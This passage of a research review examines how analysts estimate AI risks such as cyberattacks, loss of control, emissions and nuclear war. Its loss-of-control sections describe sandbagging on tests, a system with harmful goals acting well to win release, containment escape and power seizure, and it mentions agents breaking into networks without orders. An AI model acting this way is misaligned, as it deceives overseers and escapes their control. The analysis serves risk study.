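When the evidence is this thin, an analyst can give a range, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", instead of a single number. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) use such ranges in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They place a harm's likelihood in one of several wide bands, rate its severity on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic, and combine the two into one of ten risk levels.

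For likelihood, they suggest multiplying the probability that an AI capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. If these were 0.5, 0.02 and 0.3, the result would be 0.003. A second analyst who got 0.006 would put the risk in the same band, so the two could agree on its level even if neither had the evidence to show which estimate was right. The drawback is that a safeguard could halve the risk without moving it to a lower band.

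Wisakanto and colleagues also search for dangers more broadly than SaferAI does. According to Jackson and colleagues, the search covers an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect. Wisakanto and colleagues consider harm from the system's incompetence as well as its competence, and trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They are therefore less likely to overlook an unfamiliar danger, but Murray and colleagues warn that this approach could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

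### Loss of control

SaferAI designed its six steps to cover both misuse and loss of control, but the third step is hard to apply to loss of control. Criminals attacked hospitals before they had AI, so an analyst can estimate how much AI has added. The baseline for loss of control is zero, because no AI system can escape control if there is no AI, so analysts have no historical rate from which to calculate AI's effect.

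The fourth step is also difficult, because a dangerous system might deliberately do badly on a test, which is known as sandbagging. Murray and colleagues point out that if tests understate what AI can do, for this or any other reason, every risk model that relies on them will underestimate the risk. This is one source of error among many in a misuse model, but in a model of loss of control, the deception the analyst is trying to detect could itself corrupt the evidence.

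Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied a fault tree to loss of control in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). The tree starts with a catastrophe caused by an AI system that has repeatedly improved itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. It then works back to the conditions that would have to hold first, both in the system and among the people who develop and manage it. Barrett and Baum present the tree as a basis for numerical estimates, not as an estimate itself.

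A much simpler, invented tree shows how such a calculation works. Suppose a catastrophe requires a system with harmful goals (probability 0.2) that also gets free, either because its containment fails (0.1) or because its operators release it (0.5). If all three conditions are independent, the chance that it gets free is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.55, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11.

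The arithmetic is the same as for a cyberattack, but nobody has records from which to estimate these probabilities, and they may not be independent. A system with harmful goals might behave especially well so that its operators release it, which would make the true figure higher than 11%. The true figure could also be lower, since operators who notice signs of harmful goals will be less willing to release the system.

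The best-known numerical estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He divides the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
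| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still seem worth using | 40% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

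Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The total is very sensitive to the inputs. It would be 1.6% if every probability were 10 percentage points lower, and about 13% if each were 10 points higher, with the last capped at 100%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise is 40% or 50% likely. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave totals ranging from well under 0.01% to more than 75%.

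Dividing an argument into many premises can also make its conclusion look too unlikely. People hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100%, and the product of six cautious guesses is small. They may also forget that a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The same problem can affect cyber models, but analysts can compare those models' results with the actual number of attacks.

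The premises still help people find where they disagree. Someone who puts the total at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can see whether they differ mainly about when capable AI will arrive, how hard it is to make safe, or whether people could stop it. But better answers to these questions would come mostly from argument, whereas SaferAI could improve some of its cyber estimates by collecting more data.

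Developers face a related problem when they build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If the case depends on ten independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90%. Being 99.9% sure of the conclusion would require being about 99.99% sure of every claim, which is hard to justify for a system whose reasoning nobody fully understands.

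In 2026, numerical modelling of loss of control is still less developed than that of cyber risk. SaferAI planned to apply its method to CBRN weapons and then to loss of control, but in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* it said its work on loss of control was taking a very different and "more qualitative" approach. Jackson and colleagues found in September that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing them systematically.

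## Why the same method does not carry over

The researchers who built the cyber models do not present their method as a general tool. Murray and colleagues do not claim that SaferAI's six steps apply to diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. Jackson and colleagues set aside job losses and algorithmic bias, though they think some of their questions about method may apply there too. Neither group explicitly excludes environmental or geopolitical risk, so whether the method works for those risks has to be tested.

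Emissions from data centres don't fit SaferAI's equation, but analysts can calculate them more simply without it. AI's indirect effect on the environment and its effect on the chance of war are much harder to calculate. Good climate models and rough models of nuclear war exist, but they take as an input the quantity that AI might change.

### Starting events

SaferAI's equation multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the harm that follows. It does not fit a data centre's direct emissions, but only because they are simpler to model than a cyberattack. A data centre causes emissions for as long as it draws power from a grid that burns coal or gas, so there are no attempts to count and nothing has to go wrong first. An analyst can multiply the tonnes emitted by the warming per tonne, which is how the earlier estimate of 0.0001 °C a year was calculated.

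War has too many possible starting events, and Chin does not narrow them down. For nuclear war, however, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 scenarios that may cover every way one could begin. In some, a state decides to strike first, while in others it wrongly believes it is already under attack, perhaps because of a computer fault, a military exercise or a bomb set off by terrorists.

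Analysts can list the types of event that might start a war, such as a border clash or a faulty chip, and look for past cases, even though nobody could list every possible event. However, these scenarios begin late in Chin's pathway. They describe how a tense situation turns into a nuclear war, whereas the race for AI would mostly affect how often rivals get into tense situations.

Another problem is that SaferAI favours scenarios based on attacks that are common in past records, and a preventive war over AI has never happened. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias but think it may be justified because they look only 12 months ahead, when wholly new kinds of attack probably make up little of the risk. That defence doesn't work for war. Suppose border clashes kill 1,000 people every year, and a war that would kill 100 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any year. The war accounts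 for 100,000 expected deaths a year, 100 times as many as the clashes, although it may never appear in the records. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

### Indicators

An expert can link an AI model's Cybench score to a criminal gang's chance of writing certain malware. The same expert could not sensibly use an American model's score to estimate how likely China would be to launch a preventive attack on the United States. The score measures only what the model can do, while China's decision would depend on what its leaders knew about the model and what they expected its successors to do. They would not be frightened by a breakthrough that stayed secret, but they might be by a false rumour of one.

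Analysts could instead measure military budgets, export controls or encounters between warships, but specialists have no agreed way to convert a change in any of these into a change in the probability of a great-power war.

Emissions have better indicators than cyberattacks do. An electricity meter has no maximum score for AI systems to reach, as they did on Cybench, and they cannot lower its reading by pretending to be less capable. But the meter covers only the data centre, and nothing comparable measures how much extra oil companies produce because AI made drilling cheaper, or how many flights people take with money that AI saved them.

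### AI's share of the harm

Climate change and war would both exist without AI. SaferAI's method allows for such a baseline, but the increase above it is hard to measure because nobody can observe the world without AI.

For biological weapons, researchers can measure AI's effect with an uplift study, which compares people with and without AI help. They cannot run such a study on great powers because they have no comparison group. The United States and China, for example, have only one relationship, and there is no version of it without AI.

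Baselines are becoming harder to measure even for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as people build AI into their ordinary work. Public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that studies with recruited participants may become the only way to estimate AI's effect on cyberattacks, but researchers can't run such studies for war.

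Historical statistics can't fill the gap either, because great powers rarely fight each other. Suppose the chance of such a war is 1% a year and AI doubles it to 2%. The chance of 30 years of peace then falls from 74% to 55%, so 30 peaceful years would be only weak evidence that AI had not raised the risk. If a war broke out, it might have happened without AI. By contrast, if AI doubled ransomware attacks from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, security companies would notice within months, though they might still argue about the cause.

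The share of carbon emissions that AI causes directly is easier to work out, because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. To measure AI's indirect effect on emissions, analysts have to guess what oil companies, farmers and drivers would have done without it, and researchers still dispute whether the net effect is good or bad.

Not knowing the direction of an effect is worse than not knowing its size. Suppose AI adds between 1 and 3 billion tonnes of emissions a year in some industries and saves between 1 and 3 billion in others. An analyst knows both figures to within a factor of three, but the net effect could be anything from 2 billion tonnes saved to 2 billion added. Estimates in wide bands help when analysts know a harm's rough size, but not when the effect might be a benefit.

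AI could also make war less likely, for instance by reducing false alarms. Baum and colleagues picture each state as using nuclear weapons only if its inclination to do so rises above some threshold. They suggest that precise conventional weapons may raise the threshold by giving leaders an alternative. AI-guided weapons might have the same effect, but they might also raise a rival's inclination to strike early by making its missiles easier to destroy. SaferAI's equation can handle a reduction in risk, as it did for two types of cyberattack. But to find the net effect on war, an analyst would need estimates of the benefit and the harm accurate enough to subtract one from the other.

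### Feedback and reaction

The arrows in SaferAI's Bayesian networks can't form a loop, but an arms race is a loop. American spending on AI alarms Chinese leaders, so China spends more, which alarms American leaders and leads them to spend more again.

A simple calculation shows how much a loop can matter. Suppose a new AI system raises tension by one unit, and each round of reactions adds a fraction *r* of the increase from the round before. The total increase is:

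1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

The total increase in tension is twice the original increase if *r* is 0.5, five times if it is 0.8, and ten times if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or above, tension keeps rising until something else stops it. An expert may well be unable to tell whether *r* is 0.8 or 0.9, a difference that would double the total.

Analysts can get around the ban on loops by giving each quantity a separate copy for each year, so that American spending in 2027 affects Chinese spending in 2028. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but warn that it greatly increases the number of estimates needed. They point out that ten quantities form 45 pairs, any of which might be correlated. Five quantities tracked for ten years would form 1,225 pairs. Agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many actors who respond to each other, has no ban on loops, but the analyst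 still has to decide how a frightened government behaves.

Unlike storms, governments can also react to the forecast itself. A government that hears of a 30% chance of war within five years might open talks, build up its forces or strike first, and any of these could change that chance. Companies also react to warnings about hackers, but there are thousands of companies and criminal groups, so one surprising decision rarely changes the total much. By contrast, a handful of leaders can decide whether to start a war.

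Their decisions may also change abruptly. SaferAI asks experts about roughly five levels of AI capability and fills in the values between them, which works if risk rises smoothly. In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state attacked only once the expected fall in its chance of winning passed 0.3. Drawing a straight line between estimates for 0.1 and 0.5 would therefore give the wrong risk almost everywhere in between.

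### Harms that make each other worse

SaferAI models each scenario separately, but several crises may happen at once. Chin notes that several AI risks could play out together and uses the word "polycrisis" for the result. The philosopher Adam Bales develops the idea further. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and greater inequality.
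- Together these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The main argument for the second claim is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest, which leaves the state less able to act. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as when Covid's peaks left Britain's health services with little spare capacity. Rich people may be able to protect themselves from the damage and so have less reason to prevent it. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

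Bales suggests three routes to an existential catastrophe: a few people or states gain lasting control, AI systems gradually take over most decisions, or an AI system seizes power from a society too weak to resist.

Bales leaves out AI's effects on the climate and mentions nuclear war only briefly, as one of the disasters a weakened society might be more vulnerable to. Both would fit the argument. For example, a government coping with failed harvests and a wave of cyberattacks would have less attention for a border dispute with a nuclear power.

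Interactions between harms are hard to quantify because there are so many. Bales discusses seven kinds of harm, which could combine in 120 groups of two or more. Interactions also make it easy to count the same deaths twice, for instance when a cyberattack closes a hospital during a pandemic.

Critics could object that the model can't be disproved, since almost any harm can make almost any other worse. Bales gives no probabilities and aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He also sets aside AI's benefits and the interactions that would reduce harm, such as an alarming accident that leads to careful regulation, so his argument can't show whether interactions make AI more dangerous on balance. It does give a good reason not to treat the sum of separate estimates as the total risk. This reason applies to cyberattacks and engineered pandemics as much as to war.

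### What climate models leave open

Carpenter and colleagues list climate among the fields in which analysts know what could go wrong and have established ways to estimate how likely it is. They contrast it with advanced AI, where many of the possible harms have never happened and there may be others that no one has thought of. Climate scientists can measure temperatures, sea levels and rates of extinction, and can check their models against more than a century of records.

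But climate scientists start from a given path of emissions and calculate the warming that would follow. Predicting the emissions is a separate task, and the IPCC attaches no probabilities to the emissions scenarios it uses. A climate model can estimate how ten times as many data centres would affect the temperature, but it can't predict whether anyone will build them, or whether AI will lead people to eat less meat or drill for more oil.

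Climate models are still useful here because they let analysts work backwards from an amount of warming to the emissions that would cause it. For example, to add half a degree of warming, data centres would need to emit about 100 times as much as in 2025, every year for 50 years. Analysts can calculate this without forecasting AI's growth, then ask whether growth on that scale is realistic. They can't do a similar calculation for war because nobody knows how much extra tension between two governments it takes to start one.

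### Estimates of nuclear war

Researchers have estimated the probability of nuclear war, which seems to contradict the claim that it cannot be estimated. The most detailed example, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), covers only wars between the United States and Russia that begin when one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

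Their fault tree traces a false alarm through the American warning system, and they assume that Russia's works in much the same way. A signal from one type of sensor, such as a satellite, leads officers to investigate. If a second type, such as radar, seems to confirm it, they hold a higher-level conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president. War follows if the president then orders a launch. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries accept weaker evidence in a crisis, when a signal from one type of sensor may be enough.

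An invented example shows how the numbers combine. Suppose the two countries are in a crisis 2% of the time, serious false alarms occur at a rate of two a year, 1 in 10 of them reaches the leaders, and the leaders launch in 1 case out of 4. The annual probability of a mistaken war during a crisis is about:

0.02 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Barrett and colleagues had data for some of these inputs, including the number of false alarms in American systems between 1977 and 1983, and relied on historical studies and expert estimates for others. They expressed each input as a range and combined the ranges by random sampling, as SaferAI does. Their median estimate was 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The top of the range is 350 times the bottom, which makes a large difference to the estimated risk over longer periods.

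| Annual probability | Chance of at least one such war in 10 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.9% | 9% | 36% |
| 7% | 52% | 97% |

The highest figure, 7% a year, looks doubtful because it would have given the world only a 3% chance of getting through the past 50 years without such a war. But we can't use history to distinguish well between the two lower figures, since 50 years without such a war would be unsurprising under either.

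Stanford professor Martin Hellman estimates that the probability of a full-scale nuclear war is on the order of 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. This is close to the median from Barrett and colleagues, but the two estimates are not independent, because the latter used Hellman's work for the probability of a crisis. Hellman's estimate also isn't limited to wars that start by mistake, as theirs is.

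Five years later, two of the three researchers who made the 2013 estimate were more cautious. Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, but declined to calculate a probability because doing so would take "considerable guesswork". They would have needed to know how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch, but by others the submarine never came close to firing it.

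Forecasters also disagree about events in the near future. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects several predictions from autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of this happening within 12 months at 16%, and another group, Good Judgment, put it at 5%. The predictions were six weeks apart, so new information may explain part of the difference. Both groups were answering a much easier question than how AI will affect the risk of war in 2040.

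The fault tree from 2013 has no branch for AI, but an analyst could add some of AI's effects. If better software halved the number of false alarms, the analyst could halve that input. The race for AI is harder to include because it would mainly affect how often the two countries have a crisis. Barrett and colleagues treat the probability of a crisis as determined outside their model, so they can calculate what would happen if crises became twice as common, but not whether a race for AI would cause that increase.

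The width of their range also limits how precisely anyone can estimate AI's effect. Suppose an analyst knew that AI raised the risk by a fifth. That would add 0.004 percentage points a year at the bottom of the range and 1.4 at the top. An analyst could estimate the risk from a completely new route, such as an AI agent breaking into a missile-warning network, without knowing the baseline. But the race for AI mostly aggravates existing rivalries, so its effect depends on how dangerous they already were.

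A model that covers only one kind of war can also be a poor guide to policy. Barrett and colleagues found that keeping missile submarines farther from the other country's borders, or lowering alert levels part of the time, would make a mistaken war less likely. But they would not recommend either until someone had checked whether it made a deliberate attack more likely. The same caution applies to AI software that speeds up warnings.

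### Whether loss of control is any easier

It would be unfair to criticise models of war for a lack of data while accepting models of loss of control, which have even less. There have been many wars, but Jackson and colleagues observe that loss of control has no historical analogues, so analysts can't be sure they have covered the main scenarios.

Judging by the published estimates, loss of control does not appear easier to measure either. The highest overall probability given by reviewers of Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument was more than 7,500 times the lowest, a far wider spread than the 350-fold range for a mistaken nuclear war. The comparison is rough, because the first spread comes from different people's opinions about several decades and the second from a single model's uncertainty about one year. But it is enough to show that misuse and loss of control should not be grouped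 together as the two risks that analysts can measure.

Developers can study loss of control through experiments, but nobody can rerun the rivalry between the United States and China with one thing changed. Developers can put the same AI agent through a test 1,000 times, add a safeguard and run the test again. The agent might behave differently if it recognises the test, and the test might not resemble real use, but developers still learn something about the system that could cause the harm.

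How well a method works therefore depends more on the pathway than on the category. Direct emissions are the easiest to quantify, followed by common cyberattacks. Biological attacks are harder because they are so rare. Loss of control and great-power war are the hardest, for different reasons, and AI's indirect effect on emissions is nearly as hard.

### Deep uncertainty

Analysts call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on which model to use or what probabilities to put into it. The earlier dam example involved ordinary risk, because engineers agreed on how the dam might fail and better records would have improved their estimate. Under deep uncertainty, more data may not help, because experts disagree about what the data mean.

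Carpenter and colleagues distinguish two ways probabilities can fail. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but can't say how likely each one is. In the second, which John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, people can't even list the events. Carpenter and colleagues think advanced AI involves radical uncertainty because some of its harms may be unlike anything people have imagined.

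Nuclear war seems closer to Knight's description, because the 14 scenarios may cover all the ways it could start. The race for AI makes this worse by adding disagreement about how the world works. James Fearon thinks a lead in AI would not let any state conquer a nuclear power, while Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors think it might. Analysts who disagree about this would draw different pathways to war, and averaging their probabilities would not settle which pathway is real.

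Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models and checking whether they support the same decisions. Two models may disagree about the total damage but still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. This works well for data centres, because cleaner electricity reduces the harm in all of the IEA's scenarios for 2035, even though the scenarios differ widely. But models of war can disagree even about whether a measure helps, as with the earlier question of whether rivals should be open about their progress.

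The two categories therefore leave analysts with different problems. Scientists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet well enough to give a likely range for the warming per tonne, and the top of that range is little more than twice the bottom. They don't know whether AI will raise or lower total emissions, or by how much, but with a figure for emissions they could work out most of the rest.

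With war, the consequences are uncertain too. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, considers both the likelihood and the effects of nuclear war highly uncertain. If the weapons hit many cities, the resulting nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail, might kill more people than the blasts, radiation and fallout. The electromagnetic pulse might cause minor electrical faults or destroy the whole power grid. Even an analyst who knew exactly how much AI had raised the chance of a nuclear war would not know whether to multiply that increase by millions of deaths or by billions.

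## Estimates from surveys, scenarios and games

Analysts who can't model a risk reliably can still ask specialists for their judgement. Saeri and colleagues did this in a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, including environmental harm. Other researchers have had people act out a race for AI, counted newspaper articles about war, or proposed asking insurers to price hypothetical disasters. Only some of these methods produce probabilities.

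### The Delphi study

The experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among the five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the average probability of the catastrophic level for five of the risks.

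| Risk | Experts in the field | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

The 17% figure for environmental harm comes from the trade news site PPC Land's article about the study, and the other figures come from the study itself. With mitigations in place, the experts on environmental harm considered a catastrophe as likely as the experts on weapons and cyberattacks did.

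Environmental harm and competitive dynamics start at almost the same level, but with mitigations environmental harm falls by 5 points and competitive dynamics by nearly 10. Saeri and colleagues suggest that mitigations may appear to help most with the risks that start highest, because those have the most room to fall, but this can't explain the gap between two risks that start so close together. One expert on competition thought companies could reduce competitive pressure quite easily, for instance by forming a jointly owned insurer whose members police each other, but was less certain about states. An expert on environmental harm expected large models to keep consuming energy even with mitigations. Different people rated the two risks, so part of the gap may reflect who answered.

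None of the 24 items asked about war between states, so the fall to 7% for competitive dynamics is not evidence that mitigations would make war less likely. One expert did write that competitive pressures might worsen geopolitical tensions.

### What the percentages measure

Each figure is an average of what a group of people believed, as Saeri and colleagues say themselves. They warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below 10%. They also note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

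The environmental panel was the smallest of the 24, so its average is less certain. For competitive dynamics under business as usual, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. Half as many experts with equally varied views would give an interval about 1.4 times as wide, so the 17% for environmental harm could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 24%. This range accounts only for chance in which experts took part and would not capture an error shared by the whole panel.

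An average can also hide how the answers were spread. If 4 of the 34 experts had given a catastrophe a 100% chance and the other 30 had given it 0%, the mean would be about 12%, the same as if everyone had answered 12%. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so others can check the spread.

The figures for different risks can't simply be combined either. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

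1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. The risks also overlap, since an AI-designed pathogen could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative argues that most established risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years intolerable. This is a fair reason to take the survey seriously, but the argument treats a panel's average belief like an engineer's estimate of how often a dam fails, and the survey's own description of its numbers doesn't support that.

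### Why the environmental figure is so high

None of the experts' published comments explains how data centres could lead to a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues selected five comments on environmental harm to represent the wider set. Three discuss who is vulnerable and mention land, water, strained power grids, local conflicts over new data centres, and insurers whose models fail as natural disasters change. In the fourth, an expert calls environmental risk already severe without AI and expects nobody to tackle it in the current political situation. In the fifth, the only one to explain a severity rating, an expert expects minor or moderate harm wherever companies manage their energy use well.

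Some of these comments seem to be about climate change as a whole. Natural disasters are undermining insurers' models mainly because of more than a century of emissions, to which AI has added very little. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was to occur "from" a given risk, but didn't explain how to treat harm that would have happened anyway. One expert raised this problem in a comment on another risk, asking whether harm meant the absolute amount or the difference from a world without AI.

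The $100 billion threshold is another possible explanation. According to the survey's online dashboard, from MIT FutureTech, experts had to choose the highest level that any of the ten kinds of harm reached. An expert who thought the financial loss would pass $100 billion therefore had to choose "catastrophic", even if nobody died and every ecosystem survived.

Experts did reason this way about other risks. In the comments on cyberattacks, fraud and discrimination, the catastrophic level is always $20 billion a year, presumably because five such years add up to $100 billion. The comments are anonymous, so one person may have written all three. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing.

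By the same reasoning, environmental harm would almost certainly be catastrophic, since the climate damage from data centres' emissions in 2025 alone is roughly $40 billion. But most of that damage will happen after 2030, and the survey covered only the years up to then. The scale also describes the top level of financial loss as "economic collapse", which poorly describes small losses spread across the world over centuries. An expert who counted only losses before 2030, or pictured the devastation of a continent, should have given a probability close to zero.

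A consistent answer would therefore be near 100% on one reading of the question and near 0% on the others. The 17% average could easily arise if a few panelists measured harm in dollars and most did not. The published comments don't confirm this explanation, but it fits the figures better than 34 specialists each seeing a one-in-six chance of ecological collapse within five years.

### Forecasting tournaments

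In a forecasting tournament, participants compete to give accurate probabilities. Organisers often include superforecasters, who are people with a good record of prediction. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a tournament on threats to humanity, in which superforecasters and experts spent months trying to persuade each other but still disagreed almost as much at the end as they had at the start.

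According to Saeri and colleagues, tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, about 60 times the top of that range, even though it covers only one kind of AI risk.

Much of the gap may come from the tournament's threshold of 800 million deaths. As a rough guide, wars with at least 100 times as many deaths have historically been about 10 times as rare, so frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold. If AI catastrophes followed the same pattern, raising the threshold 800-fold would make them about 28 times as rare, reducing the 21.5% estimate to about 0.8%. That is still more than twice the tournaments' highest figure, but the gap is much smaller. Nobody knows whether AI catastrophes would follow this pattern, and the Delphi threshold also counts purely financial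 losses.

The forecasters also differ. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that their own panel may be less well calibrated. But superforecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, their median forecast was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it did so in July 2025.

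Saeri and colleagues also say their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, and cite a question on the website Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is weak support because an event that kills 1,000 people is far easier to imagine than one that kills a million, so similar probabilities would suggest that one group was considerably more worried than the other.

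Unlike the Delphi study, the 2022 tournament included questions about war. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 8%. These figures cover nuclear war from any cause, so they don't show how much AI adds to the risk.

Survey organisers could better estimate AI's effect on a risk by asking forecasters how likely an event is if a certain AI system exists and how likely it is if the system doesn't, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for epidemics. But the two probabilities might differ for reasons other than AI. For example, if China and the United States both build superintelligence by 2035, they probably already distrusted each other enough to race, and forecasters might expect more wars because of that distrust.

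### An earlier comparison of threats

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which is broader than the Delphi study and predates it, compared six threats: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. It treated AI partly as something that could amplify the others, including nuclear war and climate change. This approach suits environmental and geopolitical risks from AI better than the Delphi study's separate items do, because climate change and war would both exist without AI.

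However, the assessment gave no figure for how much AI might amplify a risk, so a government analyst could not use it to adjust an estimate of the probability of war. It was also completed two years before AI agents broke into other organisations' networks without orders.

### Games and strategic models

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players act as leaders of governments and technology companies during a race for advanced AI. They negotiate with each other, deal with crises, and decide how much to spend on research, security and safety. Facilitators judge what happens next.

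*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could steal what a rival had spent years developing.

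The last finding shows that games can reveal risks that planners might miss. A government planning its research budget might not think about theft until a player steals its model. Human players can also surprise the designers, and they bring some of the pride and suspicion that the language models in the earlier crisis simulations may have lacked.

If 10 of 43 games had ended in war, that would not mean a 23% chance of war, because the same small group designed the rules and the facilitators decided whether an attack succeeded. The players also had less reason to be careful, since they knew that nobody would die and that the game would be over by evening. The findings rely on what facilitators noticed, so they may overrepresent the most memorable games.

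Analysts can instead work out on paper what rational governments would do. In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues assume that AI progress is fast, that it can give one state an overwhelming advantage, and that countries fail to agree on limits. They conclude that the race would end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, a superpower that is falling behind attacks while it still can, or the developers lose control of their systems. Smaller countries could neither win the race nor stop it, so their safety would depend on decisions made elsewhere.

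The conclusion largely follows from the assumptions. James Fearon would reject the claim that AI can give a state an overwhelming advantage over a nuclear power. If AI can't do that, a superpower that fell behind would have much less reason to attack. The model is most useful for showing which beliefs lead to which fears, but a government can't use it to estimate how likely any of the three endings is.

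### Counting newspaper articles

In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022), the economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello build an index of international tension from newspapers. A computer searches ten American, British and Canadian papers for articles about wars, terrorism, or threats of either, and calculates their share of all articles. They scale the index so that its average for 1985 to 2019 is 100. If matching articles averaged 3% of the total over that period and made up 6% this month, the index would be 200.

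The index rose sharply at the start of the Gulf War, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and when Russia invaded Ukraine. A version that goes back to 1900 peaks during the two world wars. Caldara and Iacoviello found that high values tend to come before falls in investment and employment.

The index reflects newspaper coverage rather than the probability of war. Editors can only cover threats they know of, so the index may stay low while a government secretly plans an attack, and it rises most once fighting has begun. A single crisis can also get weeks of heavy coverage without becoming more dangerous.

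Separating out AI's contribution would be harder still. An analyst might build a new index by counting articles that mention both AI and military threats. Suppose that 2% of all articles mention military threats, and that the share mentioning AI grows from 1% to 10%. Even if the two subjects were unrelated, the share of articles mentioning both would rise tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%, so the index would have measured journalists' interest in AI.

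### Pricing invented disasters

American insurers already estimate the cost of attacks that have never happened. In 2024 the federal terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The programme specified the amount of caesium, the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind.

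Carpenter and colleagues want researchers to do the same for AI regularly. One group would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each was and what it would cost. The two groups would work independently, so that the people who wrote a frightening scenario would not also judge how likely it was. They would then repeat the process, each learning from the other's results.

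The approach sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An invented example shows what the imagined ones can add. Suppose the records show one AI accident every 20 years, costing $2 billion each time. The expected loss is $0.1 billion a year. The scenario writers then describe a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and the underwriters put its chance at 1 in 500 a year:

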